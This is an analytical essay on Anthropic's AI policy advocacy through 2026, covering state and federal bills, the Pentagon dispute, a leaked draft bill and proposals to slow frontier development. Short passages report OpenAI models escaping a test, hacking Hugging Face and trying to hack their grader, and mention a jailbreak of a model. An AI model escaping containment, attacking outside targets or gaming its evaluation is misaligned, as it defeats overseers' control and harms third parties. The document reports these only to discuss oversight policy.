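The large rivals' positions are a better test of the capture charge. Many opponents of SB 1047 called it an attempt at capture by the big AI companies, but OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, as Astral Codex Ten pointed out. This suggests they didn't expect the bill to protect them from competition. A critic can still say that Anthropic wanted an advantage over those three companies, because SB 53 mostly requires what Anthropic already did. But publishing a safety framework costs almost nothing by Google's standards, so the advantage would be tiny. Anthropic also later supported the Massachusetts reviews, which would burden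 it as well as its rivals.

The charge of regulatory capture is hardest for Anthropic to answer on open-weight models, which compete with Claude on price and which Anthropic has never released. In July 2026, after the release of China's Kimi K3, Nvidia's Jensen Huang organised a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI initially stayed out but later signed. Anthropic did not sign, and Sacks was among those who accused it of using safety to defend its business.

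Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists the three policies he wanted instead: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He admitted that a ban would shield American companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Legitimate American businesses would obey a ban, he said, but they were unlikely to be the criminals he worried about.

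Masnick (2026) objected in the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic just wanted to ban everything that made such models good. He has a point, because all three policies would hurt open-weight competitors. Chip controls leave Chinese developers with less computing power, and a crackdown on distillation would take away a cheap way to copy the strongest models. The tests would probably burden open models more too, because a careful tester would have to demand more of them before release. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous after release, its developer can add a filter or cut off a user, but the developer of an open model can do neither once people have downloaded it, as Amodei has argued, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

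Amodei's best reply came the next month, when Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker revived the charge on a podcast. He wrote on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. The testing he wanted would be stricter for frontier models than for those behind them, which would give challengers an advantage. He also argued that AI concentrates power for reasons unrelated to regulation, because whoever has the most chips has the most capable AI. He added that fair institutions can spread power out again, just as courts protect weak people better than mobs do.

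Lighter tests for weaker models would spare most open-weight developers, but not Kimi K3 or any other open model good enough to take a large share of Anthropic's business. The abilities that make a model a commercial threat often also make it dangerous. Someone who cared only about safety could therefore design much the same testing regime as someone who cared only about Anthropic's profits, so the design is weak evidence of its author's motives.

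Sacks's second objection does not depend on anybody's motives. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his warning that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap America against China. The DMV is the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn answers that people generally support licensing drivers, and that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. That is a good reply to the claim that regulation destroys competition, but a weaker one to the worry about delay, because it matters little if a restaurant opens a month late.

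In December 2026 Amodei said that for every opinion article he published in a major newspaper, he made many similar efforts behind the scenes that took as much of his time. He promised to lobby personally for strong rules in the states and in Washington over the following months. This did not reassure those who already suspected him. One critic, quoted by 华尔街见闻, replied that everything he did was meant to win Anthropic more power and control over who could develop AI. Openness about lobbying is welcome, but only the content of the rules can settle a charge of regulatory capture. So far the rules have mostly imposed small costs on the largest companies and none on small ones.

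### The Pentagon blacklisting

Four months after Amodei listed Anthropic's services to the administration, the administration tried to remove Claude from military work. Anthropic's contract terms forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the court's opinion, says Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days. Contractors could not use it for Pentagon work either.

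The department had used two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing lawful military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would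 probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic suffered a second setback in June, when the government barred foreigners from using its newest models, Mythos and Fable. Critics said that Anthropic had brought this on itself by talking so much about danger. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times count of public statements made in 2026. Five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI and Altman. A word count can't show why officials imposed the ban. The government lifted it within weeks, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to a video caption in Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026).

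### What the break cost, and what it says about influence

Anthropic's defenders can treat the Pentagon dispute as proof of sincerity, since a company that only pretended to have principles would have signed. The refusal was a real sacrifice, although the direct cost was modest. Based on the revenue figures in Kahn, $200 million over two years was about 1 percent of what Anthropic was earning at the end of 2025. But Amodei could not have known in February how far the government would go, and a ban on use by defence contractors could have cost much more than one contract.

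But Anthropic lost the contract for defending limits on what one customer could do with its product, not for its positions on SB 53 or preemption, so the sacrifice is evidence about something narrower than its policy advocacy. The advocacy itself lost Anthropic goodwill in the White House and drew some public abuse from Sacks. These consequences count for something, but Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about ninefold between October 2025 and August 2026, based on figures from Anthropic and Kahn.

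Sincerity also matters less to the offset argument than people on both sides assume, because a company can push for useless laws or good ones whatever its motives. Motive matters mainly for predicting what the company will do next. The events of February give some reassurance to a legislator deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next endorsement, or a voter wondering whether it will keep supporting strict rules now that it has public shareholders.

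They are much less reassuring about Anthropic's influence. Clark's early theory was that officials would eventually give more weight to companies that "showed up" for them before it was strategic. Anthropic had shown up for this administration. Amodei had attended an energy summit with Trump, his staff had joined White House events on health and education, and Claude was running on classified networks. None of this prevented an ultimatum with a three-day deadline. Either the theory was wrong or it never applied to an administration that saw Anthropic as an opponent. In both cases, Anthropic's access gave it less influence than it had appeared to.

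Federal policy moved towards Anthropic's position while the company and the administration were in court. In his August post, Amodei wrote that the administration was reportedly planning to test frontier models before release, and open-weight models as they neared the frontier. He was very supportive of this, subject to the details. Six months earlier, he wrote, most of the industry was still pushing to override all state regulation and there was no apparent federal approach. He also said that Anthropic had been advocating a testing process to the White House, so the company still had some contact there despite being blacklisted. But in July OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, and Kimi K3 had alarmed Washington, so officials had strong reasons to want testing regardless of Anthropic's advocacy.

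Anthropic may find the next Congress easier to persuade, since Democrats will control it and the company's feud with Trump's Pentagon will do it little harm with them. But Republicans still hold the White House, and any federal law will need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published on 1 December in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) said that Amodei's proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

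## Anthropic's federal framework and its leaked draft bill, June–October 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped treating transparency laws as enough. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the worst dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. Anthropic had therefore settled for laws that would show the public what was coming. Now, he said, "the risks are clearly here". He compared frontier models to cars, drugs and aeroplanes, and wanted the government to regulate them much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

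Four months later, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic said the draft represented the June proposals. Many AI safety campaigners thought it was weaker than a bill already before the House, and some thought it would make dangerous models even harder to stop.

### What the framework asked for

Amodei's main evidence was that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The Advanced AI Framework (AAIF), which Anthropic released with the essay, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. It would apply only to developers earning more than $500 million in AI revenue or spending more than $1 billion on AI research and development. It addressed biological weapons,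 cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

Developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results and explain how they judged catastrophic risks, as California and New York already required. They would also have to publish regular risk reports on the company as a whole, hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the tests and reports, and protect their models and training systems from theft by outsiders and insiders.

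The biggest change was to let the government "block or deter" the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. In his essay, Amodei added that it should also be able to reverse a release. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic's summary gave no percentage, but even 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be $332 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

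Amodei had asked the Senate for compulsory testing in 2023, but a year later Anthropic argued against letting California judge companies' precautions before any harm occurred. The framework returned to something like the 2023 position in more detail, and Amodei put more emphasis on protecting against abuses of official power, such as political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He suggested that a government agency or private bodies could do the testing, but the government would have to authorise and inspect the private ones.

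Anthropic also said that Congress should preempt state laws only if it passed a federal law "at least as strong as the framework", and only on the safety matters that the federal law covered. States would remain free to regulate everything else, such as child safety. These conditions gave everybody a standard for judging any later bill, including Anthropic's own.

### The bills already in the House

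Two members of the House had been negotiating their own bill. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had championed the 2025 moratorium, had tried for months to find a Democrat to support preemption, according to LawAI. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that she was motivated by the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, Anthropic's model. Mythos may have contributed to this bill as much as Anthropic's lobbying did.

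The pair released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, and that one safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a LessWrong post, called the draft the best-drafted federal AI bill to date, after its writer went through all 269 pages with the help of Claude Fable.

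On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a follow-up to the LessWrong post, noted that this had taken only seven weeks.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would assign most duties to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, who would set minimum requirements for companies' safety plans. Larger developers would face stricter rules. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it followed its plan. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed evaluator to judge, at least every six months, whether its precautions were good enough. The government could revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had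 approved turned out to be poorly protected.

The bill has weak points. It counts a company's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass even if it were very dangerous. It covers only models above 10²⁶ operations, and the under secretary could raise that threshold but never lower it. It would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported in December that it would not override stronger state laws. But the bill that critics compared with Anthropic's draft in October had started with much the same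 preemption.

According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relayed a Punchbowl report, the three senators had nearly agreed on a bill about advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require developers to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to issue injunctions. The story rests on unnamed sources. If it is right, Anthropic had enough influence to delay a bill that the Senate majority leader was negotiating, which is more than anyone has shown for its role in most of the state laws. It is much less clear that the delay was good for safety, since Anthropic wanted the bill to be stronger on disclosure but weaker on enforcement.

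### What the leaked draft would do

Politico published its story on 16 October, citing three people who knew of Anthropic's effort. The draft, last edited on 29 September, was unfinished. Its findings section was empty, its penalties were blank or in brackets, and its title was undecided. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the 37-page text never mentions Anthropic. But an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the proposals in the AAIF, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," the spokesperson said.

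The draft keeps the framework's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and includes a revenue test of $500 million. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and have outside evaluators assess their models every 180 days. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

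The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

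States would lose the power to make their own rules on safety disclosures, incident reports and outside evaluation. They would keep their laws on children, privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and how companies use AI.

Some of the draft's least attractive features are also in the FRONTIER Act. That bill uses the same 50-person and $1 billion figures, lets developers pay for their own audits on the same condition, and makes its emergency orders the only way federal officials can restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's draft reaches further in one respect, because it applies to models trained with a tenth as much computing. The two bills differ most in who checks the evaluators and who can stop a model first. Hashim praised the Anthropic draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

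### One dangerous model under both bills

Suppose a company covered by both bills has a model on the market in 2027. An evaluator starts a four-week assessment of it on Monday 1 February. A week later, the evaluator discovers that the model gives people without scientific training reliable help making and spreading a lethal virus. The evaluator finishes the rest of the assessment on Monday 1 March.

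Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours of deciding that the risk is imminent, which makes the deadline Thursday 11 February. The secretary can issue a provisional order the same day, based on a preliminary judgement. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and can stop the company from developing the model, using it internally or selling it.

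The company can then ask for a quick administrative hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can go to a federal court after that. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 28 March. To issue a final order of up to 90 days, the secretary needs a full written finding by then. Renewing the final order requires a new finding. A company that ignores an order faces fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic took in that much about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the threat of criminal charges, which applies to wilful violations, is probably a better deterrent than the fines.

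Under Anthropic's draft, the 72 hours run from the end of the assessment. The evaluator could warn the government in February, but it would not have to do so until Thursday 4 March. Commerce department lawyers would then have to prepare a detailed case, because the evaluator's findings are not conclusive. If they file it on 8 March and the judge takes a week to rule, the suspension starts on 15 March and first comes up for renewal on 29 April.

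On these assumptions, the model stays available 32 days longer under Anthropic's draft, 21 because of the reporting rule and 11 because of the court. The court delay is deliberate, but the reporting delay looks like a drafting mistake, which Anthropic could correct by starting the reporting period when the evaluator discovers the danger.

In practice, a responsible evaluator would call somebody on 8 February, and most developers would withdraw such a model without an order. The law matters when a developer disagrees with the evaluator. The developer's lawyers would then have a good argument that no attack is "imminent" until somebody is planning one. The FRONTIER Act makes that argument harder because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A model that would help anybody who asked arguably presents such a risk already.

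### How the draft differs from the framework

| Issue | Framework, June | Draft bill, September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁵ operations | Same | None |
| Risks that justify blocking | Biological, cyber, loss of control, automated research | Biological, cyber, loss of control | Narrower |
| Level of risk | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable and imminent risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Harder to meet |
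| Evaluators | "Qualified"; government and industry set standards | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Weaker |
| Evaluations | Regular | Every 180 days | More precise |
| Who can block a model | The government, with safeguards against abuse | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | More restrictive |
| Penalties | Tied to worldwide revenue | Left blank or in brackets | Undecided |
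| State laws | Overridden only by an equally strong federal law, and narrowly | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Broader |

Anthropic can defend some of this. In its June summary, Anthropic said policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch approach" and tighten it as models improved and evaluators gained experience. A court process might also count as one of the safeguards it had asked for.

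But a law that starts light needs a way to be strengthened later. The draft never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and it takes those subjects away from the states. Only Congress could strengthen the law, and Amodei had written that June that Congress can take several years to act, enough time for AI to go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses. The draft was not as strong as the framework, so by Anthropic's own condition it was too weak to override state laws.

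### The criticism and Anthropic's first reply

The critics included people Anthropic might have expected to support it. Alex Bores objected to the bill even though an Anthropic-funded network had backed his campaign for Congress. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry". *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company long seen as a promoter of safety and now on the defensive.

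The main objections in Hashim's article were to the evaluators and the court. Because evaluators would not need a licence, Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This is a familiar problem wherever companies choose and pay their own inspectors. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, but its evaluators risk their licences if they approve something dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would risk little more than their reputations, and a reputation for leniency might attract customers.

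The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, so a judge would have to form an independent view of subjects such as virology. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

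That omission could determine the outcome of some cases. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $8.3 billion in revenue every 45 days. If one model brought in an eighth of that, suspending it for that long would cost the company about $1 billion, as much as the smallest catastrophe the bill covers. That loss would be certain, while the catastrophe might never happen. A judge who simply compared the two could refuse to suspend a model that everybody agreed was dangerous. The comparison would come out differently for a virus that might kill millions, but the draft should have required it.

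Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a long post. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted the post and attacked it point by point. Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, so Anthropic wrote one and shared it with a few of them. The draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language.

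Cimino gave way on preemption, promising new wording to make clear that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a lab can shut down its models. He explained that the draft included preemption because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation somewhere. That is a fair point, and Obernolte and Trahan had evidently reasoned the same way. But a company that wants strong rules does not have to offer the concession in its own first draft. Mowshowitz objected that circulating such a text shows legislators what Anthropic would settle for.

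Cimino's account of Anthropic's past position was less convincing. He said Anthropic had wanted Congress since 2024 to override state safety laws only with "a very strong federal standard". But in June 2025 Amodei proposed a national transparency standard that could supersede state laws but would not have required independent testing.

Cimino answered that Anthropic had taken the thresholds from California law, which is true, and that it was probably time to revisit them. Mowshowitz agreed that the thresholds had always been a compromise, but thought that politics had changed since and that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face had shown why they were too high.

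Cimino defended the principle of blocking models but left room to change the details. He said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, and that the bar could not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He compared the process to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz thought the comparison inadequate because a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He also noted that under the workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has been told, and hear the employer's arguments after the danger has stopped.

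Hashim and Mowshowitz both thought the draft came about because Anthropic had become more afraid of what the Trump administration might do to the company than of what unregulated AI might do to everybody. Anthropic had reasons for that fear, and the strongest had arisen only four months earlier.

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers against the model. The order was aimed at foreign users but in effect suspended access worldwide, according to *Check Before Launch* by Third Way, a centrist think tank that wants compulsory testing.

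Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. No systematic government testing had shown the model to be more dangerous than its rivals. Third Way says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks, after Anthropic added safeguards.

The order was also at odds with the administration's stated policy. Earlier that month Trump had signed an executive order on AI which said it did not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the administration's actions since April amounted to licensing in practice.

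Both sides of the argument over Anthropic's draft can cite this episode. Mowshowitz took it as proof that the government already takes models down first and argues later. He thought the government had handled this terribly, damaging relations with allies and the reputation of American technology, and that a formal procedure with a quick appeal would be much better. People who want a judge involved from the start can answer that an official acted within days on one company's report about a competitor's product. Even if the jailbreak was real and serious, as the added safeguards suggest, nobody outside the government could tell whether Anthropic was getting the same treatment as OpenAI.

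Neither bill would clearly have prevented it. Cimino said that Anthropic's draft left the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. The FRONTIER Act limits only restrictions that officials impose because of an imminent catastrophe. Under either bill, an administration that wanted to punish Anthropic could therefore have called its order an export control. The court requirement would then have slowed mainly the officials who followed the new procedure.

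### Before the order or after it

The case for going to a judge before issuing an emergency order is still stronger than the anger over the draft suggested. An order does its damage at once, and a company that wins in court later doesn't get its customers back. The threat of one might make a developer drop its objections to, for example, the use of its models for mass surveillance. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that review after the fact can be fairly quick, though. On 26 March, about three weeks after Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one of the designations as probably unlawful retaliation. A court that moved as fast could lift a wrongful 45-day order about halfway through, but the developer could still lose many customers in those three weeks. The FRONTIER Act provides for a quick hearing, but it would be held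 inside the department that issued the order.

Prior review could also make the power easier to use. A commerce secretary acting alone to suspend a popular model would be accused of favouritism whatever the evidence, while a judge's order would carry more authority. Amodei similarly argues that agencies work more rigorously when they have to justify themselves in court.

However, mistakenly stopping a company does less lasting harm than failing to stop a dangerous model. A company can recover from losing two weeks of sales to a mistaken order, but no later ruling will undo the escape of a model's weights or the release of a virus made with its help. The company will also hold most of the evidence. The government's main source would be an evaluator that the company chose, and the draft would require officials to build a separate case before they could stop anything.

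Nearly everybody accepts that courts should have a say, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants the government to write binding standards and test developers itself, would allow emergency orders only with "prompt judicial review" (*Frontier AI Framework*, 2026). An order that took effect immediately but lapsed after a few days unless a judge confirmed it would meet most of Anthropic's concern with little loss of speed. So would requiring a judge's approval first, if judges could act within hours and before hearing from the company.

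Letting evaluators certify themselves is harder to justify. Licensing evaluators would not give officials the power to shut down a model, and Amodei had asked in June for evaluators that the government authorised and inspected. ARI also insists on government approval of private evaluators. It would allow only narrow preemption, and only in return for a strong federal law, a position very close to the one in Anthropic's framework.

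### Amodei's explanation

Amodei gave his account on 7 December, in the same long post where he defended his record on SB 1047. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported that he admitted mistakes. He said some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and his team had gone beyond its task by turning the concepts into a complete document. He said that the wording on preemption was too broad and that he had not read the text, which he described as less than a formal bill. He also said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

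This may well be true, since the draft was rough and its preemption wording contradicted a condition that Anthropic had published three months before the last edit. But it doesn't fit the company's first response. When Politico asked about the text in October, Anthropic's spokesperson called it a bill, said it represented the framework and recommended that Congress act on it.

It also compares badly with 2024, when Amodei spent hours a day on SB 1047 and wrote most of Anthropic's July letter himself, even though a federal law that replaced the states' rules would matter far more than one state's bill. By 2026 Anthropic was a much bigger company with a much bigger policy team, and its chief executive can't read everything. Still, people who defend building frontier models to gain influence over the law are relying on Anthropic to take care over what it asks for, and it gave Congress a text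 that its chief executive had not read and later partly disowned.

Amodei's admission was about preemption. Cimino had already said that the bar for blocking a model could change, but in EconoTimes's report Amodei did not withdraw the court process or the self-certified evaluators. The court process is consistent with what he has argued elsewhere, but the evaluators do not match his June essay. He has yet to explain why Anthropic's draft left out the government inspection he had asked for.

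## Proposals to slow development and the dispute over Anthropic's record, September–December 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had asked for laws on transparency, testing and chip exports, but none meant to slow American AI companies. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 30 November he published a sequel with five principles for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic was taking on its own.

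Anthropic's earlier advocacy for transparency laws might do some good that makes up for the harm of speeding up AI, whereas a slowdown would reduce the harm itself. The delay is also easier to compare with the acceleration, because both can be measured in months.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Amodei gave two reasons. He said AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

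His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

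He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They would check the company's safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law made that difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

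Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed with the idea within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and Washington called it a hoax. Washington's attitude changed quickly, and by the end of November Amodei could point to a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

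If Amodei's essay brought about the accord, it was one of the most effective pieces of advocacy in Anthropic's history. But the incidents that changed his mind had also alarmed officials, and he mentions the accord without claiming credit for it. The essay may have mattered most by showing that a leading developer would accept evaluators on its premises, which made it harder for rivals to call the idea unworkable.

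### Five principles for a law

The November essay turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. A company would assess a frontier model's risks each time it began training the model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test frontier models. The government could block a release, internal use or even training if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but only through a well-defined administrative process.
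3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. The government could block the training or deployment of models that reached set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

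The waiting period is the newest of these ideas. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's reasoning. AI companies have used models for years on mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, which nobody needs to ban. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build the next one, without human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to do. A regulator would struggle to draw a line between these extremes by listing forbidden activities. A waiting period avoids much of this difficulty because it restricts when a company may use the new model for any capability research.

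The November outline also fixed much of what critics had disliked in the draft bill leaked six weeks earlier. Amodei now wanted the government to license evaluators, who could have certified themselves under the draft. The outline covered the start of training as well as the releases and emergencies that the draft had dealt with. Amodei also no longer offered Congress a broad override of state laws. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" for safety rules, with states free to go further in most areas.

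On liability, Amodei moved away from Anthropic's 2024 position, which relied mainly on the threat of lawsuits after a catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that liability is not enough alone and that regulation should be added to it. In Amodei's view, complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz, who had been one of the harshest critics of the leaked draft, strongly agreed with him on preemption and liability.

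### What Anthropic does without a law

Amodei presented Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following the principles voluntarily. By Parekh's account, he called them experiments rather than permanent commitments.

| Matter | What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | At the start of training and of internal use | Publishes risk reports, with redactions |
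| Testing and blocking | Tests by government or licensed testers, with power to block | Has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
| Embedded evaluators | Compulsory at every frontier company | Has begun working with them |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | 14 days, as a trial |
| Slowing when safety lags | Blocks on training or deployment | Has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving staff to safety work |

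The delay moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

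Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capability researchers. The company also restricted the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Of these measures, moving researchers is probably the most direct way to slow AI development, since they stop working to make models more capable. How much it slows Anthropic depends on how much of their old work AI can now do.

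The pause in releases has a more limited effect. It reduces the pressure on rivals, who react to the models they can see, and lowers Anthropic's sales. But Anthropic's researchers can still use an unreleased model after 14 days. Because the company's models now speed up its research, its progress can continue while releases are paused.

Critics were most scornful of the gap between the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants for everyone and the 14 days he accepts for Anthropic. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. He favours "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which its supporters call SURA.

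The gap has a reasonable defence. A company that waits alone falls behind companies that don't, while a law binds them all equally. A person can similarly support higher taxes without sending extra money to the treasury. If Anthropic waited 90 days after every model, other companies might soon stop copying its practices, and the models that overtook its own might be less safe.

That defence explains why Anthropic's wait is shorter than the legal one, but not why it is only 14 days. The company had just decided it could postpone a training run for 42 days. During the wait, it can still use the new model for safety and security work, and its researchers can use older models for everything else. The promise also covers only models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", and because it is voluntary, Anthropic decides which models those are.

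Investors do not seem to have thought any of this would cost Anthropic much. Parekh, citing Reuters, says Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, and some investors may think that a careful company is less likely to suffer a disaster. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic had just made a major sacrifice.

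### How much time the waits would buy

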